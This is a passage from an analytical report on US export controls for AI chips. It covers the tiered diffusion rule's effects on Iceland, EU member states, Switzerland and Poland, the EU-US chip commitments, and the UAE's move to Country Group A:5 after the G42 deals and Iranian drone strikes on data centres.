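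Norwegian attention has so far centred on a different company, Bitdeer, a Singapore-based firm that began in cryptocurrency and owns a data centre at Tydal in central Norway. Valle (2026), in *Nye amerikanske KI-restriksjoner kan ramme norske datasentre*, reported that Bitdeer could be drawn into the dispute over chip exports because it was planning a centre in Malaysia whose largest customer would probably be the Chinese technology company Tencent. The immediate problem is in Malaysia, and Bitdeer would need a licence in Norway only if it rented similar amounts of computing power from Norway to a Chinese customer.

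### Iceland: hosting from the second tier

Iceland is a founding member of NATO and shares northern Norway's advantages of a cold climate and plenty of renewable power. But it was the only Nordic state outside the first tier, according to the list in Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs*.

This made no practical difference to research, since the exception for small orders would have covered a machine the size of Gefion. Commercial data centres would have been affected more. Iceland's quota for 2025 to 2027 would have covered about 13,000 GB300s, a quarter of Microsoft's first order at Narvik. A developer looking for cheap northern power for a project that size would have had to choose Norway, Sweden or Finland, or persuade a much larger cloud company to own the chips.

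The tiers came at an awkward time for Iceland, where data centre construction was already under way. Less than three weeks after BIS announced them, Statistics Iceland's *Statistics External Trade 31 January 2025* (2025) attributed a rise in imports of investment goods to the development of data centres. Iceland imported goods worth ISK 130.7 billion in December 2024 and exported goods worth ISK 86.9 billion.

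If the Icelandic government objected to its place in the second tier, it did so quietly. The European Commission protested publicly on behalf of EU members, which do not include Iceland. The Icelandic government may also have seen little to gain from disputing a quota that would not have affected ordinary buyers and that BIS abandoned within months.

Icelandic policy has concentrated on access to computers in other countries. The Government of Iceland's *Aðgerðaáætlun um gervigreind*, the AI action plan for 2025 to 2027, includes a survey of the infrastructure the country will need and cooperation with a European AI factory. Reykjavik University's *ISK 1.4 Billion Allocated for Iceland* (2025) reports that in October 2025 EuroHPC awarded ISK 700 million towards a national centre for AI and supercomputing, half of the centre's ISK 1.4 billion budget. University of Iceland's *1.4 billion krona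 collaborative project massively boosts Iceland's AI infrastructure* explains that the centre will connect start-ups, small companies and public institutions to the LUMI AI Factory in Finland.

Iceland was the tenth country to join the original LUMI, and both academics and companies can apply for its share of the machine. When Iceland joined, Ebba Þóra Hvannberg, a professor at the University of Iceland, said that shared projects mattered especially to a country with a small population. But Iceland is not one of the six countries paying for LUMI-AI, so its users will have no national share of the new machine and will reach it through the support network and EuroHPC's own calls.

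The repeal of the tiers helps Iceland's data-centre owners most, and they face the same choice as those in Narvik between foreign tenants and local users. The repeal does not give Icelandic researchers a larger machine, because their budget was always the limit on what they could buy.

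## The European Union's objections and Europe's second tier

Iceland's government said little in public about its place in the second tier. The European Commission protested on the day of the announcement, because the diffusion rule of January 2025 had put EU members in different tiers.

Ten EU member states were in the first tier and could buy AI chips almost freely: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other seventeen faced quotas on large orders. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate, lists them: four older members (Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal) and all thirteen countries that have joined since 2004 (Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Cyprus and Malta).

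Some press lists of the ten EU members in the first tier are wrong. Tom's Hardware's *EU protests new US AI chip restrictions* includes Norway, which is not in the EU, and omits Spain. The copy of the rule at AGORA shows both countries in the first tier.

Together, the seventeen EU countries in the second tier had quotas worth about 850,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, probably far more than they would have bought. But they could not pool their quotas, and Malta, with just over half a million people, had the same quota as Poland, with about 37 million.

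### Was the EU a security risk?

The EU's commissioners for technology and trade objected in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. They argued that the United States would itself gain by selling the EU advanced chips without limits, and that the EU cooperated closely with Washington on security and was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already raised the matter with the Biden administration and hoped to settle it with the next administration.

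BIS's stated concern was diversion, but the two commissioners gave no evidence about it, and BIS had published none against the seventeen member states. Digitimes reported speculation that BIS saw some of their leaders as too friendly to Russia, or some of the states as close enough to non-allied countries to serve as intermediaries.

Friendliness to Russia might explain why Hungary was in the second tier, but it cannot explain why Poland and the Baltic states were. Geography does not explain the tiers either. Finland, which has a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, was in the first tier, while Portugal, whose only land neighbour is Spain, was in the second. Nor did BIS reward military effort. Poland, in the second tier, spent about 4 per cent of its GDP on defence in 2024, the highest share in NATO, while Spain, in the first tier, spent the lowest share.

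The Commission's position is therefore fairly strong if it means that the seventeen member states in the second tier were no riskier than the ten in the first, but weaker as a claim about the whole EU. Member states share a list of controlled goods, but each one issues its own export licences and does its own enforcement, so BIS had some reason to judge them separately.

Šefčovič went further in November 2026, during a later dispute over chipmaking machines, insisting that there was "no leakage" from the EU, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). That is hard to accept as a general claim, since the EU has had to adopt its own measures against companies that reroute European goods to Russia through third countries.

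### Quotas inside a single market

In their statement, the commissioners mentioned "selected EU Member States" but not the single market, in which goods move between members without customs checks. Members of the European Parliament raised the single market in a question to the Commission, saying that the tiers divided member states and endangered the EU's common approach to AI. Parliament debated the question on 11 February 2025 but did not vote on a resolution.

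In the Euronews article *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*, Davies gives the example of a buyer in Germany who wants to take chips to Austria. No customs officer would stop the shipment at the border. Would the importer then have to apply for a licence in Austria?

Under the rule, BIS rather than Austria would issue the licence, and responsibility would fall first on whoever moved the chips. US law treats a shipment from one foreign country to another as a "reexport", and BIS required a licence for reexports as well as for exports from the United States.

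**Example: one company, two offices.** A Munich company owns 2,000 H100s and wants to move them to its own data centre in Vienna.

Under EU law, AI chips can travel by lorry from one member state to another without an export licence, because most goods with both civilian and military uses don't need one within the EU.

The shipment to Austria would need a licence from Washington under the diffusion rule. The first-tier exception covered only chips that stayed in first-tier countries, and the shipment is too large for the small-order exception, which was capped at about 1,700 H100s a year. BIS would presume approval because the company has its headquarters in the first tier. It is unclear from the rule's text whether the chips would then count against Austria's quota.

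If the company moved only 1,000 chips, it could use the small-order exception, but it would still have to send BIS a certificate for a shipment within the EU.

With no border checks, the United States would have had to rely on companies' fear of American penalties. EU law did not protect companies from those penalties. The EU's "blocking statute" forbids companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, but it applies only to listed American measures, mainly on Cuba and Iran.

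The tiers would also have complicated joint purchases by member states. If BIS had treated EuroHPC as an ordinary buyer from Luxembourg, where it is based, all its machines, including those in Germany and Spain, might have had to share one small-order allowance.

In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, a note for the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) also called the division inconsistent with the common market. They expected it to weaken the credibility of American digital diplomacy in the EU.

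The single market is a sound argument for giving all EU members the same status, but it does not settle which tier they belonged in. If chips can travel freely from Germany to every other member, then chips in Germany are only as well protected as the weakest member's controls allow. A cautious official could have concluded that all 27 members belonged in the second tier. The Commission therefore also needed the EU's security record to show that they belonged in the higher one.

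### What the second tier stood to lose

The table compares some European machines and orders with a second-tier country's quota of about 50,000 H100s. Only some of them were in second-tier countries. The others show how much of the quota a machine of that size would have used there.

| Machine or order | Country | Tier | In H100s | Share of a quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older EuroHPC machines | Luxembourg, Czechia, Slovenia, Portugal | Second | about 550 in total | 1% |
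| Alps | Switzerland | Second | about 10,700 | 21% |
| JUPITER | Germany | First | about 24,000 | 48% |
| LUMI-AI, from 2027 | Finland | First | perhaps 46,000 | 92% |
| Nscale's order for Microsoft at Sines | Portugal | Second | about 48,000 | 96% |
| 100,000 GB300s, as in a full gigafactory | Not decided | | about 380,000 | 760% |

The first row addresses an early worry about supercomputers in second-tier countries. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported that five of the nine supercomputers EuroHPC had commissioned were in those countries. One of the five, in Bulgaria, opened without AI chips. The other four had about 1,750 of Nvidia's older A100 chips between them, about a third of what one buyer could have ordered every year without a licence.

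Holger Hoos, a founder of the European AI research network CLAIRE, told Science|Business that the real difficulty would be upgrades, because an AI factory built in 2025 would be out of date within three years. The lower rows of the table support this, since the quota would have had little effect on machines built around 2021 but a severe effect on those planned for 2027.

Poland objected most loudly. On the day BIS announced the rule, Digital Affairs Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski told parliament that Poland would lead Europe in building AI factories, according to Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies*. In a translation published by Small Wars Journal, President Andrzej Duda said Poland had landed in a "second basket" of less trusted countries. PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* reported that the Polish embassy asked Washington for its reasons. Gawkowski's deputy,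 Dariusz Standerski, later said the outgoing administration had been unable to give a specific reason.

Polish industry wrote separately in the Polish Information Technology Society's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), sent on behalf of three organisations. The letter called the decision an "unpleasant surprise" and asked for a place in the first tier.

Wójtowicz and Zaręba were calmer about the immediate effects. Poland had about 5,000 advanced AI chips, mainly in universities and research centres, which they put at 10 per cent of the limit. They thought the full 50,000 would probably be enough to train an effective model. Poland's position was slightly better than they suggested. BIS did not count chips shipped before 2025, so Poland would have started with its whole quota unused.

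They worried more about the long term. They estimated that 50,000 chips would not be enough for a private company to build a leading model, so Poland might have to import the most advanced models and could miss the goals of its digital strategy for 2035. Standerski also described the limits as a long-term problem, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). But a Polish company could still have bought up to 320,000 H100s by 2027 if it had obtained national approval, which depended on four US departments.

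**The Baltic states** would hardly have noticed the quotas, since none of them had a machine near the small-order limit. They objected to their status, because they had the same terms as countries with no American alliance despite spending heavily on defence and being among the states most exposed to Russia. PISM reported criticism from several of the countries that joined the EU since 2004. The submission that DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a digital industry trade association, sent to BIS on 9 May also names Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

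DIGITALEUROPE asked BIS to treat the EU as one entity and put all member states in the first tier. It argued that the caps could prevent second-tier countries from building computing clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, and that restrictions that divide allies would damage trust and joint research. Its members include American technology companies, so the submission was not a purely European view.

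**Portugal** shows how quickly a harmless quota can become a serious constraint. Antonia Hmaidi of MERICS told Davies that Portugal was not buying big data centres then but might be in five years. Less than a year later, in October 2025, the London company Nscale agreed to install about 12,600 GB300 chips for Microsoft at Sines, on the Portuguese coast. Those chips total about 756 million TPP, almost the whole of Portugal's quota until the end of 2027. Nscale could have sought approval as a global cloud company. The Sines chips were about 6 per cent of the 200,000 it had contracted to supply to Microsoft, so they would have come under the 7 per cent limit only once it had installed nearly all the others.

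**Switzerland** had a larger public machine than any country in the EU's second tier. Alps, at the national supercomputing centre in Lugano, opened in September 2024 with about 10,700 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which have about the same TPP as H100s:

10,700 × 15,800 ≈ 169 million TPP

One national computer would therefore have taken about 21 per cent of the country's quota if its chips had counted. As with Poland, they would not have, because Nvidia had delivered them before 2025. A replacement would have counted, and one with the same number of GB300s would have used about four-fifths of the quota, leaving little for Swiss banks, drug companies and cloud providers.

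Alps also supports PISM's view of what a second-tier country could do. Swiss researchers used about 4,000 of Alps's chips to train Apertus, an open language model released in 2025 that is useful but not among the leading models.

Switzerland is outside the EU, so the Commission did not speak for it. DIGITALEUROPE named Switzerland among the countries the tiers had harmed, but it proposed first-tier status only for EU members.

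### How much the protest achieved

The second-tier countries had four months before exporters had to comply. Wójtowicz and Zaręba advised them to work together, to use Poland's presidency of the EU Council, which ran until June, and to ally with American companies such as Nvidia. Standerski said Gawkowski had raised the chip limits with Vice President JD Vance at the Paris AI summit in February. He told a parliamentary committee that the new administration would review comments until 15 May, according to Polskie Radio, and he thought Poland had a good chance of reaching the first tier.

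Poland never got there, because BIS abandoned the tiers on 13 May. The Commerce Department announced the decision two days before the comment period closed and only four days after DIGITALEUROPE filed, which makes it less likely that the European submissions were decisive.

The form of the decision also suggests that industry pressure mattered more than the EU's objections. Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis had told Davies that moving a European country to another tier would be fairly easy under the regulations. BIS could have met the EU's request by adding seventeen names to a list. Instead it freed sellers from the tiers in every country, including India and Malaysia, as American industry wanted. Clarke reported in *Europe joins protests against Bidens' AI chip sales restrictions* that Nvidia and the US-based Semiconductor Industry Association were already protesting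 when the Commission joined them. Microsoft also urged the new administration to lift the limits on a group of US allies.

Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, quotes two reasons from the BIS press release. One was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", which industry had also argued. The other was the damage to relations with "dozens of countries" that the rule had downgraded to the second tier. The official explanation therefore included the EU's complaint, or one very like it.

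Most likely, the change of administration made withdrawal possible and American companies pushed for it. European governments gave BIS a diplomatic argument for something it already had reasons to do. Under the same protests, a Biden administration might have moved Poland and Portugal up a tier and left the rest unchanged.

The November 2026 rule does not settle the matter either. None of the five countries that Johnson lists as newly subject to licences is in the EU. This is in line with what the Commission asked for in January 2025, but BIS gave diversion as its reason and did not mention European objections.

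### The joint statement of August 2025

The European Union and the United States discussed AI chips again in the summer of 2025 as part of a tariff dispute. President Trump had threatened a 30 per cent duty on European goods. The two sides agreed on a ceiling of 15 per cent for most goods and published a joint statement on 21 August.

In it the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to work with the United States to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, so that technology would not leak to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States would try to make chip exports easier once those requirements were in place.

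At CSIS's estimate of about $25,000 for an H100, $40 billion would buy:

40,000,000,000 ÷ 25,000 = 1.6 million H100s

That is nearly twice the combined quotas of the seventeen second-tier members. But the figure is only a declaration of intent. The Commission does not have $40 billion to spend on chips and cannot tell private companies to buy them. Cloud providers would have placed many of the orders anyway, so the EU's promise may add few purchases.

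The security clause is probably the more important concession. The EU was offering something like the assurances that would have doubled a country's quota under the diffusion rule, and offering them for all its members, although BIS was not enforcing a quota against any of them. The Commission had said in January that the EU was not a security risk. Seven months later it agreed in principle that European rules should move closer to American ones.

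Analysts had disagreed about whether Trump would use chips as leverage. Eitel thought he might refuse to raise a country's cap until it spent more on defence. Hmaidi doubted that he could persuade security-minded officials to trade away chip controls and expected him to use tariffs instead. Trump did threaten the EU with a tariff, as Hmaidi expected, but the EU also promised to buy chips as part of the bargain.

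### AI factories

The EU also responded by building AI factories, which it had started doing before the diffusion rule. The EU uses the term for a supercomputer suited to AI, with a support service that helps start-ups, small companies and researchers use it. EuroHPC chose the first seven sites in December 2024, six more in March 2025 and another six in October, for a total of nineteen in sixteen member states.

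Ten of the nineteen are in countries that the diffusion rule put in the second tier:

- Greece and Luxembourg, from the first round
- Austria, Bulgaria, Poland and Slovenia, from the second
- Czechia, Lithuania, Romania and a second site in Poland, from the third.

Smaller states such as Latvia and Malta have "antennas", which give local users remote access to a factory elsewhere. Switzerland has one too.

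The three rounds totalled roughly €2.5 billion in EU and national funding. Under the joint statement, the EU intends to buy chips worth about fourteen times as much. Some factories use existing computers, and others are waiting for new ones. JUPITER, the German machine in the table, opened in September 2025. EuroHPC ordered LUMI-AI and the Swedish machine only in 2026, so the largest additions will not arrive until 2027.

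Each factory adds to Europe's dependence on American chips. Science|Business noted that EuroHPC's machines rely on processors from a handful of American firms, mostly Nvidia. Philippe Notton, chief executive of the French chip designer SiPearl, wanted EU research money to favour alternatives to Nvidia's CUDA software, because researchers who write their programs for CUDA will keep buying Nvidia's chips. He also called the US controls "very good news" for European chip designers, because they might persuade politicians to invest. He had an obvious interest in such investment, and a European rival to the H100 would need far more money than the EU has yet offered.

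### Gigafactories

At the Paris summit in February 2025, four weeks after the Commission's protest, Ursula von der Leyen announced that the EU would mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories with about 100,000 of the latest chips each. President Emmanuel Macron pledged €109 billion for France, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Closed Door or New Opportunity* (2025), which asked whether Nvidia would gain more than European companies.

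The diffusion rule would have kept a project of that size out of most second-tier countries. A hundred thousand H100s would have been twice a country's quota, and 100,000 GB300s more than seven times the quota. An approved national company could have bought about 84,000 GB300s by 2027 if it met all the security conditions. The EU's largest AI project would therefore in practice have been limited to the ten first-tier members, whatever the merits of the other bids.

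After BIS dropped the rule, member states from both tiers showed interest in hosting AI gigafactories. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 proposals covering sixteen member states. Poland and the three Baltic states jointly proposed a "Baltic AI gigafactory" at an estimated cost of €3 billion.

By July 2026, seventeen months after the Paris summit, the EU had still not chosen the companies or the sites. The mid-sized type in which Denmark wants a share would start with the equivalent of about 5,700 GB300s, roughly a seventeenth of the computing power of 100,000. A project that small would have fitted within Poland's quota.

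### The dispute widens in 2026

The EU objected in 2025 to unequal treatment, but events in June 2026 showed that this argument helps little against a restriction on everyone. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials learned of a technique for getting round the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check the nationality of users on shared cloud systems, so it switched both models off worldwide.

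The Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against international partners, according to Reuters' *EU assesses impact of US AI restrictions on Anthropic models* (2026). But the order made no distinction between partners, and Germany, Poland, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency all lost access on the same day. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Brussels had to negotiate with the White House rather than Anthropic. Anthropic has since released a newer version of Fable to the public.

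Having the chips in Europe would not have helped, because the models belonged to an American company. The episode therefore strengthened the case for European models more than for European data centres, and French politicians called for more support for Mistral, the EU's main developer of large models.

In November the United States proposed to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. EU governments complained that the proposal's definitions were vague and that it could limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). They also objected to the American use of the word "superintelligence".

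The EU has a stronger bargaining position in its dispute over the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies. The main target is ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs. In January 2025, Hoos had named ASML as Europe's only source of leverage and warned that using it might ruin the company.

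Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands against the bill at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarises a Politico report. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," Šefčovič said afterwards. He offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing".

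Portugal was the only one of the six to have been in the second tier. The others include the Netherlands and Germany, which have the most to lose because ASML is Dutch and two of its key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. In 2025, the EU members most affected by American controls were buyers with little to offer in return. Several ministers raised the bill directly with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said they would have to see what Congress decided.

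## The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) bargained with Washington, while the European Commission protested against its members' treatment and had little to offer in return. The UAE's main AI company gave up Chinese suppliers, the government promised to invest in American data centres, and the country supported the United States in a war. In late 2023 every Emirati buyer needed a US licence for AI chips. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the group for the closest US partners, which includes Denmark, and let the Emirati government and a short list of companies buy AI chips without a licence.

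### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

The licence requirement dates from 17 November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). It affected G42, an Abu Dhabi company that develops AI and builds data centres, more than any other Emirati buyer. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company.

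American officials worried that chips or know-how would reach China through G42, which had Huawei equipment and Chinese investments. G42 agreed to give up both during the talks over licences.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and both companies gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments. The deal gave an American company an inside view of G42 that an export licence could not have provided.

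BIS still reviewed each sale. The diffusion rule would have replaced these reviews with a published quota for the country and a higher limit for G42 if it won approval as a national company. When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, Emirati buyers went back to applying for licences under the 2023 requirement.

### The agreement of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department abandoned the tiers, President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling in Abu Dhabi of an AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such site outside the United States. The two governments also agreed on a framework for cooperation, the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership".

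In return for Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The American centres belong to Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

The campus begins with a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which is expected to cost $30 billion. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. The diffusion rule had offered second-tier countries a choice between a national operator under strict conditions and an American one, and the UAE chose American operators in Emirati-owned buildings.

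Neither government published the number of chips. The agreement reportedly allows the UAE to import 500,000 advanced AI chips a year, with 20 per cent for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. That would leave 400,000 a year for American companies operating in the country. If all of them were Nvidia's GB300s, the yearly total would be:

500,000 × 3.8 ≈ 1.9 million H100s

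This is 38 times the quota the diffusion rule would have given the UAE for three years. G42's one-fifth share alone, about 380,000 H100s a year, is more than the rule would have let an approved national company accumulate by 2027.

With so many chips, the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The Narvik site in Norway has less than a twentieth of the campus's planned capacity.

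### Chips and power so far

The Commerce Department took six months to announce a large approval for G42. In November 2025 it authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42's allowance equals about 133,000 H100s, which is more than twice a second-tier country's old quota but about a third of G42's annual share under the reported agreement.

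G42 promised to manage the chips under what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance procedures. Its announcement, *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, describes this environment as approved under Commerce Department guidelines.

The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that the first batch of chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after the ceremony. He did not publicly say how many chips it contained, so construction is a better guide to progress than deliveries.

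| | Planned or reported | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for the UAE | 500,000 a year | First batch arrived in May 2026 |
| G42's share | 100,000 a year | Up to 35,000 authorised in November 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | First 200 megawatts built, not yet in service |
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | Nothing in service |

In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). The builders missed that date. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, announced in December 2026 that it had finished the two buildings and was starting to commission them (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). The partners originally aimed for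 the end of 2026, so the delay is small for a project of this size, especially one built during a war. A similar centre in Ajman, another emirate, ran more than a year late.

The research group Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s at a cost of $7.6 billion. That is about 67,000 GB300s, so the November 2025 authorisation would fill roughly half of the two buildings. At the same ratio, the reported allowance of 500,000 chips a year would need about 1.5 gigawatts, more than the whole of Stargate UAE, so the campus could not use them all. Since mid-2026, construction and power have limited the campus more than American permission has.

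Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach 1 gigawatt in early 2028, using newer chips with the computing power of about two million H100s. Under the diffusion rule, G42's limit as an approved national company would have been 270,000 H100s at the end of 2026. That would have been enough to fill the first 200 megawatts, but not the rest.

### Drone strikes on data centres

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, a campaign Washington calls Operation Epic Fury. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces.

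On 1 March drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A drone landing nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that one can take over when another fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

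The effects spread quickly to customers, and banking and payment services failed (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Iran hit Amazon's sites again later in the war, and during a truce the company still expected repairs to take months (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

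Iran made clear that it had chosen such targets deliberately. In March the Revolutionary Guards declared Middle Eastern sites linked to 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, legitimate targets, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

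The UAE is revising its plans. Six people familiar with the matter described the changes to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times carried in September. The first gigawatt will stay where it is, with more protection from air attack. The other four gigawatts will probably be spread across several sites around the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and may put military data inside mountains in the north. G42 said work was going ahead as planned and that it reviewed the details continuously. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

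Spreading the computers out limits what one missile can destroy but gives G42 and BIS more sites to guard and inspect. The war exposed a risk that American chip policy had mostly ignored. BIS wrote the diffusion rule's security conditions to prevent theft and diversion, and none of them would stop a drone. American operators reassure Washington about who uses the chips, but their presence gives Iran a reason to attack.

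### What group A:5 changed

The war damaged the UAE's data centres and improved its standing in Washington. On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4, and added it to A:5. According to Ata in *Major US boost for UAE*, minister of state Saeed Al Hajeri pointed out that no other Arab country had reached A:5.

Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule widens access to licence exceptions but keeps the underlying licence requirements. Some press coverage wrongly gave the impression that the whole country could now buy AI chips freely.

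The 2023 licence requirement for AI chips exempts countries in group A:5, so moving the UAE there would have freed all its buyers from the requirement if BIS had done nothing else. BIS therefore wrote a special rule, stating in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that it will keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE by name, except for buyers on a new list. A university in Copenhagen can order H100s without asking BIS, but a private university in Dubai cannot, although Denmark and the UAE are both in A:5.

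The new list, Supplement No. 8, has three groups of buyers. The table adds the companies that are not on it.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips | Other goods open to A:5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
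| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | Licence, with a favourable review | No |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and all others | Licence | No |

The last column refers to the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception, which lets approved buyers receive many sensitive goods without a licence if the parties keep records and meet certain conditions. It covers some military equipment, satellites, and goods for oil production and nuclear power. American cloud companies can use it to import thermal cameras to guard their data centres. Leaving D:4 also ended American restrictions on supplying the UAE's longer-range drone programmes.

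The notice sets no limit on the number of chips and does not mention the 500,000 a year or the 80 per cent for American companies. Those terms may still bind the two governments privately, but a supplier that ships to G42 does not have to check them.

The conditions cover who receives the chips and what happens to them. The company that takes delivery and every end user must be on the list, but purchasers and middlemen need not be. If G42 bought 1,000 GB300s and installed them in a Dubai bank's server room, the bank would be an end user and the supplier would need a licence. If the bank instead rented time on chips in G42's data centre, it would probably not be an end user, because it would never receive the hardware. The rule gives Emirati companies a reason to rent from G42 or an American cloud provider rather than own machines.

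Approval also leaves in place the controls on how the chips are used. These have become more important since November 2026, when BIS added a limit on remote access. G42 can buy any number of GB300s without a licence, but it needs one to give a company with a Chinese parent remote access to more than about 200 of them.

Companies outside the eight, including American ones such as Anthropic, must apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Companies on the list also face fewer compulsory filings with the US committee that screens foreign investment (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*). This is useful to the UAE, which has promised to invest in American data centres.

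**G42's deadline** is the most unusual condition. Its approval and Core42's expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects both to become American companies by then. If they do not, they will have to apply to keep their status. The notice does not define an American company. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Emirati officials have indicated G42 plans to have mainly American owners.

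BIS expects the whole change to save about 50 licence applications a year. The number is small because the trade is concentrated, and a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### Washington's reasons

BIS gave military cooperation as its first reason. The notice describes decades of joint work against Iran and its allies. It also says that the United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and that the UAE played a key role in Operation Epic Fury, but it does not describe that role. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), makes the same two points in its opening sentence.

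The notice also gives commercial reasons. The UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and the notice values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI construction with investment in American AI infrastructure.

Emirati officials had made the military argument themselves. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House after the war began. They cited India, which received better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner in 2016.

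BIS gives less detail in the notice about diversion, its original reason for requiring licences. It calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and mentions that it keeps an export control officer there, but it gives no figures for inspections, seizures or missing chips. The UAE may well have improved its controls since 2023, but the notice doesn't show by how much. In January 2025, Poland was left out of the first tier despite its high defence spending, but eighteen months later, under another US president, military support was the main public argument for raising the UAE's status.

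### The dispute over the change

Because G42 could now buy the most advanced chips without limit, critics again raised concerns about China. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reported the fear that Beijing could end up renting the computing power. This concern was sound in July, because although the UAE had promised to cut its AI ties with China, American law placed no clear limit on renting to Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule addressed much of this concern, though Chinese companies can still rent amounts below its threshold.

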